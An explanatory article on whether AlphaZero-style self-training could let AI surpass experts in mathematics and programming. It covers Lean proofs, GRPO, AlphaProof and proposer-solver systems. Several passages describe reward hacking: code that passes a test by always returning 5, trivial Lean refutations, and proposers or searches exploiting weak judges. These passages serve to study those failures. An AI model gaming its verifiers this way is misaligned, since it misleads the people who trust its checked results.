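# Could AI systems that train themselves surpass human experts in mathematics and programming, and could people learn from their solutions?

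## What would an AlphaZero moment for mathematics and programming be?

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The London company DeepMind presented it in December 2017. It began with random moves and the rules of each game, played millions of games against itself, and within a day or two was beating programs that already played better than people. In an "AlphaZero moment" for mathematics and programming, an AI system would practise on problems, with a separate program automatically checking its attempts, until it could prove theorems or write software better than the best human experts. The computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux (2025), in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, suggested that mathematics could be next after Go, because in both a machine can easily verify whether it has "won".

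People who argue about this tend to conflate three questions: whether AI systems surpass experts, whether self-training is the cause if they do, and whether anyone understands what the systems found. The answers can differ, as they did in Go. Self-training here means training on attempts that the system produced itself and that an automatic check selected or scored.

### From human games to none

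AlphaZero came at the end of a line of programs that used less and less human data. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained the original AlphaGo. They first trained a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time. The network then played earlier versions of itself, and training favoured moves from won games. The improved network beat the one trained only to imitate humans in more than 80% of their games. AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

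*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random network weights and learned by playing itself, without the human games used to train earlier versions. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

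AlphaZero used nearly the same method to learn three games, with a separate copy trained for each. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the networks. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarised a fuller evaluation, which used longer games and, for Go, 13 days of training instead of 34 hours.

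| Game | Training time, 2017 | Games of self-play, 2017 | Opponent | Match of 100 games, 2017 | Evaluation of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 won, 72 drawn, 0 lost | 155 won and 6 lost out of 1,000 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 won, 2 drawn, 8 lost | 91.2% won |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60 won, 40 lost | 61% won |

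AlphaZero played only other programs in these matches, but we can safely infer that it was better than people because it beat programs that were stronger than the human champions. Chess programs had been at that level since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, twenty years before AlphaZero. AlphaZero was new in how it acquired its skill. Stockfish evaluated positions with features that human grandmasters had devised and programmers had tuned for years, none of which would help it play Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

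AlphaZero started with slightly more than the rules. Besides perfect knowledge of the rules, its designers gave it a grid-shaped input that suits a board, a coding of the legal moves, and the typical number of legal moves in each game, which set how much random exploration to add. They gave it no human games, opening book or advice on what a good position looks like.

### The training loop

AlphaZero is built around a neural network with adjustable numbers θ. Given a position s, the network outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a value v between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. Before training, both outputs are random.

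The program does not simply play the move that p favours. It runs a tree search, 800 simulated lines of play for each move during training. Every simulation walks down from the current position and at each step picks the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is Q, the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus for moves that look promising and have had little attention:

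U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the network's probability for move a, N counts how often the search has tried a move, the sum runs over all moves b from that position, and c sets the strength of the bonus. (This c is a different constant from the one in the training formula below.) When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the program passes that value back up the path. After 800 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, π. Moves that kept leading to bad positions end with few visits even if the network rated them highly, while moves it underrated can end with many. The program also adds random noise at the top of the tree so that it tries unlikely moves.

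The program plays a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and goes on until the game is over. The rules then give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Every position of the game is now a training example with two targets, and training changes θ so as to lower

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the predicted value was far from the real result. The second is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The last keeps the adjustable numbers small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. Suppose there are two legal moves, the network gave them p = (0.7, 0.3) with v = 0.1, the search produced π = (0.2, 0.8), and the player won. The first two terms come to 0.81 + 1.03 = 1.84. A network that instead gave p = (0.3, 0.7) and v = 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.53 = 0.78, so training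 adjusts the network towards outputs like these. The updated network then plays the next games, and the process repeats.

Each round can exceed the last because the search plays better than the network that guides it. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero's network an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Training teaches the network to choose, without searching, the moves that the search needed hundreds of simulations to find. The next search is then guided by a stronger network and plays better still. The result z ties training to actual wins and losses, because it is determined by the rules of the game rather than by the network's own evaluation.

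None of this guarantees progress in every round, so AlphaGo Zero replaced its old network with a new one only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continually, and it still improved.

### Proofs, programs and automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier can automatically check whether an attempt is correct, even though there is no opponent or final board position.

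For proofs the most important verifier is Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Here is a small theorem in it:

```lean
theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) : 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) :=
  (Nat.mul_add 2 a b).symm
```

The first line is the claim that for any natural numbers a and b, the even numbers 2a and 2b add up to twice a + b, which is also even. The second line is the proof. It applies the distributive law, which Lean already has, to 2, a and b, and uses the equation from right to left. Lean's kernel, its small core program, checks that the second line proves exactly the claim in the first. If the claim were 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * a, the kernel would reject the proof. Longer proofs build on Mathlib, the community's library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language is called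 formalization, and a person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should.

Programmers have tests. This Python function finds the largest gap between neighbouring numbers once a list is in order, and the last line tests it:

```python
def largest_gap(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return max(b - a for a, b in zip(xs, xs[1:]))

assert largest_gap([1, 9, 4]) == 5
```

The function passes the test, but so would one that ignores its input and always returns 5. The real function also crashes on a list with a single number, a case the test doesn't include. Unlike a Lean proof, which covers every a and b, a test covers only the cases that somebody thought of. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system in training finds the equivalent of "always return 5" and gets a high score from the verifier without doing the work that the task was meant to require.

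Most systems that now write proofs and programs are language models, which are neural networks trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. Imitation alone takes such a model roughly as far as its examples go. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts imitation with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In imitation, someone supplies the problem, the worked reasoning and the answer, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. In RLVR, the developer supplies only a problem x and a verifier that checks the answer. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer y, the verifier returns a reward r, and training adjusts the model to raise the expected value of r over many problems and attempts. If two attempts out of sixteen pass, training makes attempts like those two more probable, whether or not a person would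 have written them.

That last possibility is why people make the comparison with AlphaZero. But AlphaZero used no human games, whereas a language model that enters RLVR has already been trained on a large part of what humans wrote about mathematics and code. An AlphaZero moment could therefore mean superhuman skill learned with no human data (the strict sense) or superhuman skill from self-training that starts from a model trained on human text (the loose sense). Despite its title, *Absolute Zero* falls under the loose sense, because Zhao and colleagues started from models that had already learned from human text and code. The self-training stage itself uses no outside problems. The model invents its own programming tasks and learns by solving them, and a program checks its answers by running the code.

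### Whether self-training is the cause

It is easy to credit a Go program's success to the wrong cause. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, 100–0, but the two programs differed in their networks as well as in their use of human data. When Silver and colleagues tested the network designs separately, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the older program's two networks into one added about 600 more.

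Their better experiment kept the design fixed and changed only the training. One network learned to predict human experts' moves, and the other learned from self-play. The first was better at predicting what professionals would do, but the second beat it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that self-play improved the program beyond what imitation achieved, but much weaker evidence that starting from human games does harm. AlphaGo Master started from them and still became superhuman, and its loss to AlphaGo Zero has other possible causes, including its handcrafted features. The equivalent experiment for a language model compares the same model before and after self-training. A high score by the finished system isn't enough to show that self-training helped, because the score may be due to the human text, a larger model, or more computing time per problem.

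### What counts as surpassing an expert

Being better at chess means winning more games, but being better at mathematics or programming can mean at least three things, and a system may achieve one long before another.

The easiest AlphaZero moment to measure would be beating experts in contests. Contest problems are short, and the people who set them know that a solution exists. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Research-level questions are a harder test. For the First Proof challenge in February 2026, mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data and gave entrants one week to solve them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts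 of human help.

A system that solves a problem no expert had solved has a stronger claim to surpassing them, though how strong depends on who had tried. The mathematician Adam Wagner used reinforcement learning to answer four open questions. He turned the search for counterexamples into a game that gave higher scores to guesses closer to refuting a conjecture. One of the questions had been published for only a week, and Wagner told Quanta Magazine, for *In New Math Proofs, Artificial Intelligence Plays to Win*, that none were very important conjectures. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is discussed in a later section, is a far more important open question. The equivalent in programming would be an algorithm faster than any that specialists had found.

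Doing a whole project is different from solving a set problem. A mathematician decides which questions deserve a year's work and invents definitions that make them tractable. A software engineer finds out what users need and keeps a large system running while those needs change. None of this work comes down to a single result that a proof checker or a test could verify, so superhuman scores on checkable problems don't show whether AI can do whole projects.

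### Four levels of learning from a solution

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, said of AlphaZero and similar systems that "we can actually learn from the new knowledge they produce". Learning from a machine's proof or program could mean four things, and the theorem about even numbers is enough to show how they differ.

The least a reader can understand about a solution is that it is correct. Anyone who trusts Lean's kernel knows this once it accepts the proof, without reading any of it. Following the steps takes more. The reader can say what the distributive law states and check that, read backwards, it gives the theorem, but may still feel that nothing has been explained. Grasping why it works means seeing that an even number of coins can be split into pairs, and that putting two such collections together leaves no coin unpaired. Someone who has grasped this can also say why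 the argument fails for two odd numbers. Using the idea elsewhere means noticing that the argument works for groups of any size, so that two multiples of 3, for example, add up to a multiple of 3, and then recognising the same pattern in a problem that does not mention even numbers.

These levels do not always come in order. On one of Wagner's conjectures, the program ran out of computing power before it found a counterexample, so there was no correct solution to accept or follow. But Wagner said the shape of its best guess made it "completely obvious what you should be trying", and he finished the construction himself.

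## How far does the board-game recipe carry over?

Wagner could treat his conjectures as games because he could score how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Most problems in mathematics and programming lack such a score, and they differ from chess and Go in other ways that affect training.

| Feature | Chess and Go | Proofs in Lean | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Exact: the rules decide who won | Exact, for the statement as written | Partial: tests cover a sample of inputs |
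| Possible steps | A limited list of legal moves | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Opponent | A copy of the player, always at its level | None | None |
| Goal | The same in every game | Someone chooses what to prove | Someone chooses what to build |

### What the verifier checks

Lean's kernel checks proofs about as well as the rules of Go decide games. It takes little compute to run and accepts a false proof only if it has a bug. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that language models have improved most where such a check exists. They say a verifier should track the truth, take far less compute than producing an attempt, and remain reliable when a model trains against it. In their view, only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games meet all three conditions.

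That overstates what running a program shows, which is only how it behaves on the inputs tested. A function that fails on 1 input in 100 passes twenty random tests with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Training makes the problem worse because the model becomes more likely to write any program that passes, including programs that fail only on untested inputs. A developer can instead prove in Lean that the program is correct for every input, but someone has to define "correct" formally.

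The kernel can't tell whether people wrote what they meant. Fermat's last theorem for cubes says that no two positive whole numbers have cubes that add up to the cube of a third, and mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that this is true. Suppose someone writes it in Lean and forgets the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the following is a valid proof that the statement is false:

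```lean
example : ¬ ∀ a b c : Nat, a^3 + b^3 ≠ c^3 :=
  fun h => h 0 1 1 rfl
```

The proof uses 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel correctly accepts it, and a system rewarded for proving or refuting statements would earn a reward here without doing anything interesting.

The same question applies to new results. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic had posted a Lean formalization of a claimed proof that VP ≠ VNP, credited to one of its Claude models. The problem is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians had not yet checked the claim. Lean's kernel can check the steps, but a specialist has to confirm that the Lean definitions of VP and VNP are the usual ones.

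This difficulty is manageable in mathematics, because a statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. It is worse in software. The full specification of a hospital's booking system could be as long as the program, and the staff may not know what they want until they have used the system.

### Unlimited steps and long paths

An empty Go board offers 361 places for a stone, but a proof has no fixed list of possible steps. One example is Euclid's theorem that for any number N there is a prime larger than N. A standard proof uses N! + 1, the product of all the numbers from 1 to N, plus 1. None of the numbers from 2 to N divides it, so its prime factors are all larger than N. The expression N! + 1 doesn't appear in the theorem, and a prover could have written down infinitely many others. Human text helps most with this choice, because a language model that has read textbooks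 gives N! + 1 a decent probability, whereas a system starting from random symbols would have almost no chance of writing it.

Some mathematical problems do have a short list of legal moves but can still be much harder than chess. One example is the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a problem in group theory that is about sixty years old. According to the conjecture, a few permitted moves can always turn certain complicated descriptions of a trivial object back into the simplest one. An average chess game takes 30 to 40 moves, according to Caltech, while research problems of this kind can need a million or more steps. The physicist and mathematician Sergei Gukov, who led a Caltech project on the conjecture, likens it to a Rubik's Cube where "you won't know if you are on the right path until the very end".

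Gukov, Ali Shehper and their colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning program easy cases first and then harder ones, and it learned to join moves into long sequences that they call "super moves". Using small computers, they ruled out families of possible counterexamples that had been open for roughly 25 years, though they did not settle the conjecture. So the recipe can produce new mathematics when a problem already looks like a game and someone arranges its cases in a sensible order.

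### Why hard problems give no signal

AlphaZero could start from random play because even a game of Go between two weak players has a winner, so every game gave it something to learn from. A model that is equally weak at proving theorems fails every time, which leaves it no successes to learn from.

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

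1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is about 6% for p = 0.001 and over 99% for p = 0.1. More attempts help, but a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts at p = 0.001 and about 3 million at p = 0.000001. Partial credit would ease this problem. A program that passes seven tests out of ten can earn more than one that passes none, but the kernel rejects a nearly complete proof just as it rejects nonsense.

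Problems that are too easy are also useless, because of how the training compares attempts. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of G attempts at one problem and gets rewards r₁ to r_G. Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

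Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. If 2 attempts out of 16 pass and a pass is worth 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, the top of the fraction is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. (Programmers usually add a tiny number to the bottom of the fraction so that the computer doesn't divide zero by zero.)

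A group is therefore useful only if it contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ. For 64 attempts, the probabilities are as follows.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 64 | Both successes and failures in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 47% |
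| 0.999 | almost 100% | 6% |

### Setting the problems is half of the task

The best difficulty lies in the middle, and a short calculation shows why. On average an attempt earns p. A success, with probability p, beats that average by 1 − p, and a failure, with probability 1 − p, falls short of it by p. The average squared difference is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 and only 0.001 at p = 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges the differences within a mixed group but can't create any when all the group's rewards are the same.

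Problems also become less useful as training goes on. The model may solve a problem half the time today and 99% of the time next week, and by then training on it improves the model very little. The model needs a steady supply of new problems that get harder as it improves, which researchers call a curriculum.

Self-play in board games automatically provides a curriculum. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model plays both sides, so the opponent improves as the model does. Against an equal, a player wins about half of the games that aren't drawn (a little more when moving first), and an attempt carries the most information when the chance of success is 50%. A theorem's difficulty doesn't adjust to the learner, so a person or a system has to choose which theorem to try next.

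Li and colleagues tried to bring the opponent back by having language models write new two-player games for a smaller model to practise on. A good part of the work was writing games fit for training. In GG-Bench, an earlier project they cite, a language model wrote 1,000 games, but only 126 passed basic checks, such as whether the code ran and whether a trained player could win. Code that runs may still implement a different game from the one described, so Li and colleagues had a second model write each game again from the same description and discarded any game for which the two versions produced different outcomes.

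The smaller model's average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 when it learned to imitate a larger model's play, and to 64.9 after it played against itself. This is an encouraging sign that training on games can improve other kinds of reasoning, but self-play added only 2.4 of the 19.4 points, and the rest came from imitating the stronger model.

Mathematics written by people is another source of problems. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist then at Google, argued that a system could learn general reasoning by teaching itself to formalize ordinary mathematical writing, a task called autoformalization. Textbooks and papers contain far more mathematics than Mathlib does, from school exercises to research, and people have already judged most of it worth writing down. Szegedy also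 expected autoformalization to help with writing software.

No kernel checks whether a theorem has been translated correctly. This is a smaller problem in training, because a model can still try to prove or refute a mistranslated theorem, such as the botched version of Fermat's, but it matters a great deal when someone announces that a machine has proved a famous conjecture. Human writing also becomes scarce near the research frontier, where there are open problems but few easier ones leading up to them.

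A model could also invent its own problems, as in *Absolute Zero*, where a proposer sets problems for a solver. The proposer's job is hard because each problem has to be solvable, checkable, new and of the right difficulty for the current solver. Yang and colleagues point out that a new task is useless if nothing can evaluate the outcome, and that a good verifier achieves little if the tasks are always familiar.

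Difficulty alone is also a poor guide to which problems the proposer should set. If the proposer is rewarded whenever the solver succeeds half the time, it could keep setting multiplications of numbers just long enough that the solver gets half of them wrong. The solver would get better at multiplication, but not necessarily at other mathematics. Yang and colleagues warn that the parts of such a loop can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or declines.

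### Problems worth solving

The rules of chess set AlphaZero's goal, which is checkmate. In mathematics, the kernel checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the proof is any good. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If both versions prove the same statement, the kernel accepts both. A developer could reward short proofs, since a computer can count lines, but no comparable count measures whether a definition will be useful to other people or a theory explains anything.

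Another model could judge what is interesting, but a search over many attempts could then find whatever that judge overrates. In a small experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar generated up to 2,048 candidate programs for a task and kept the one with the highest score. When the score came from running the programs, the chosen program matched 83% of the target outputs. When it came from a crude model that looked only at features such as which instructions appeared, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 10%, while the model's scores kept rising. They made the judge crude on purpose, and a stronger judge held up considerably better in their tests with real language models. But they could check the judge against correct outputs, and there are no such outputs for checking whether something is interesting.

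David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, give a more ambitious answer in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They admit that programs like AlphaZero never made the jump from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences instead of an expert's opinion of the attempt. A user would state a goal, and a neural network would combine suitable measurements into a reward. The combination would then be adjusted according to how satisfied the user was with the results. Silver and Sutton argue that a system can't discover strategies that experts underrate if it relies on those experts to judge its actions before the results are known.

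This is more convincing for software than for mathematics. A running program produces plenty of measurements, such as its speed, error rate and energy use, and its users can complain. The nearest equivalent for a theory is whether mathematicians find uses for it, which may take decades to become clear. But people can keep choosing the problems, so a system could still beat experts at proving the statements it is given, even without a verifier for how interesting they are.

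### Whether to start from human text

Silver and Sutton also believe that human data is running out as a source of progress. They argue that imitation can reproduce much of what people can do, but that new theorems lie beyond the existing data. Their main mathematical example is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This supports their view that practice is valuable, but it doesn't show that a system would do better without the human proofs, so it is evidence for an AlphaZero moment only in the loose sense.

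Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue self-training in the strict sense. It plans a system with no pre-training and no imitation, which would learn everything from its own actions in "a world built to teach it", according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of its investors. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that by September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. It does not appear to have published a research result yet. The funding and hires show that investors and experienced researchers take the plan seriously, which is weak evidence that it will work. Many researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic think that language models can still improve a great deal,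 according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

Sutton's current position fits awkwardly with a purpose-built world. He co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their view that synthetic data is "a big mistake" because the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator. That worry is reasonable for software, which has to cope with real users and networks. It applies much less to formal proofs, because a proof in Lean only has to satisfy Lean's rules, which don't approximate anything.

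Some early evidence suggests that a system can learn general skills with no outside data. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes an experiment by researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford in which two models started from scratch. One wrote short programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the next symbol. The first model got feedback on how much its exercises helped the second learn, which is a more direct target than middling difficulty. With more computing power, the second model became steadily better at predicting text, images, music, code and DNA that it had never seen in training, and the exercises came to include the Fibonacci sequence. However, the models were small, and predicting the next symbol falls far short of proving a theorem. The researchers expect such training to help systems learn faster from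 real data later, so it would prepare them for human text more than replace it.

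## How do AI systems train themselves to prove theorems?

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, follows AlphaZero's method more closely than most of its rivals do, but it started from human text. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team replaced AlphaZero's game board with Lean and trained the system on about 80 million statements translated from human problems. Other systems invent some or all of their own problems, and one of them, Minimo, starts with only axioms.

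### Proof search in AlphaProof

A "position" in AlphaProof is what Lean displays partway through a proof: the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A "move" is a tactic, a short command that changes the position. One example from Hubert and colleagues is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, as in Euclid's proof.

A neural network with 3 billion adjustable numbers reads the current state of the proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Every tactic subtracts one point, so short proofs score best. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof, and then only the part with the longest proof counts. If one part takes 3 tactics and the other takes 7, the score for the two parts together is −7 instead of −10. This rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

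AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's tree search, adapted for proofs. Because the possible tactics are unlimited, it tries only a sample of the network's suggestions, drawing more at positions that the search visits often. When a goal splits into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since every part must be proved. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a move. It keeps extending the same tree until it finds a proof or runs out of computing time, and Lean's kernel checks the result.

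### Training on translated problems

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Self-training began only after these two stages, and it required problems to solve.

People had written far too few problems in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand as examples. The team then let the model practise on problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and kept a translation if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to that version. The finished model turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem in many different ways.

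Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's single best attempt was right only 60% of the time. The wrong translations were still useful for practice, because AlphaProof tried at random either to prove or to disprove each statement and could learn from either result.

Another program, the matchmaker, chose which statements AlphaProof practised on. It favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved on only some recent attempts, which kept practice at a middling difficulty. It returned less often to statements that AlphaProof always or never proved, and gave a statement more search time after each failure, up to a limit. The network then learned to imitate the steps of its own successful proofs and disproofs. These updates excluded failed attempts, and Mathlib steps made up 10% of each batch.

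The main self-training stage took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's specialised chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 chip-days, and imitating Mathlib took about 10.

Throughout the main stage, Hubert and colleagues tested the network on problems excluded from that stage. Its success rate started at the level of the version that had only imitated people and rose steadily. The final network solved about 30% of past non-geometry Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't match this even with far more search. The versions had the same design and differed only in training, so this is good evidence that self-training caused the improvement.

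### Practising for a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further after receiving the problem. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and statements that might serve as steps in the proof. It then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these variants and the target problem, using the same prove-or-disprove loop as before.

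| Average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates. Practising on variants clearly helps, but the result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as the 12-hour search, so the table doesn't show how much better practice is than searching with the same amount of computing.

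AlphaProof used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training, while human contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

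Human experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand, though they couldn't translate one of the combinatorics problems during the first day. Their help probably didn't change the result, because in a side experiment the automatic translator correctly handled all three problems that AlphaProof solved. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof ("Find all functions such that..."), and Gemini supplied 500 guesses for these. AlphaProof quickly refuted 99% of the wrong guesses on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest.

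The human contribution to training was much larger, although AlphaProof learned to find proofs largely by practice. People wrote the million original problems, the text for the first training stage, and Mathlib, including its definitions, its theorems and many of its tactics. The team added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics to fill gaps, and gave Gemini 791 examples of how to vary a problem.

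### Systems that invent problems

By the end of its main training, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its 80 million statements, so it had few useful ones left to practise on. A model that proposes statements can keep adding new ones. In *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover), Dong and Ma (2025) trained a language model in Lean as both a proposer, which writes conjectures, and a solver, which tries to prove them.

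STP's proposer earns a reward for conjectures that the current solver can only just prove. It starts from theorems the solver has already proved and writes related conjectures. The solver attempts these along with the original problems, trains on its correct proofs and tries again, a method called expert iteration. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that the proposer and solver cooperate, whereas most mathematical theory about self-play covers opponents. So the existing proofs that self-play between opponents converges don't apply here.

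Dong and Ma compared STP with expert iteration without invented conjectures, which tends to stall once the solver stops finding new proofs. STP proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of problems translated into Lean. The best earlier system, which used expert iteration, had proved about half that share. But *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics, even when the starting theorems were varied, and that training could be unstable.

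In April 2026 Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to prevent this. Their proposer starts from a problem that the solver has failed to prove and writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores each new problem for how relevant it is to the unsolved one and how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

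If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − s, so it is higher for harder problems. It is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. R_guide is the guide's score, from 0 to 1.

### One round with even numbers

Suppose the solver tries to prove that the product of two consecutive even numbers, 2n(2n + 2), is always divisible by 8. It fails on all eight attempts, so it learns nothing from the problem directly. The proposer then writes four variants (the real system writes one per unsolved problem in each round), and the solver makes eight attempts at each. The numbers in this example are invented.

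| Proposed statement, for every natural number n | Successes | R_solve | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n(2n + 2) is divisible by 2 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| n(n + 1) is even | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 2n(2n + 2) is divisible by 16 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| n(n + 1) is even, or n² = n + 5, or 3n = 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The first statement is too easy. The third is false, since 2 × 4 = 8, so it has no proof. The second is the right difficulty for the solver. It can be proved by writing 2n(2n + 2) as 4n(n + 1), which is divisible by 8 because n(n + 1) is always even.

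Training now makes the solver more likely to produce proofs like its two successful ones, and the proposer more likely to write statements like the second. In the next round, the solver may prove that n(n + 1) is even in six of eight attempts, and use the same idea to solve the original problem once. The statement about n(n + 1) would then earn the proposer at most 0.25 for difficulty, so training would make the proposer more likely to write harder statements.

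The fourth statement shows why the guide is there. It is the second statement with two added equations that no natural number satisfies. The additions make it a little harder for the solver but no more useful. If the reward depended only on difficulty, this statement would get the highest reward in the table.

### What guidance added

Something similar happened when Bailey and colleagues removed the guide. More than 80% of the proposer's statements eventually had conclusions joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver was proving more practice problems than before and making less progress on the ones that mattered. (In *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026), a system for verified programs, the proposer could fail in another way, by writing more and more invalid tasks.)

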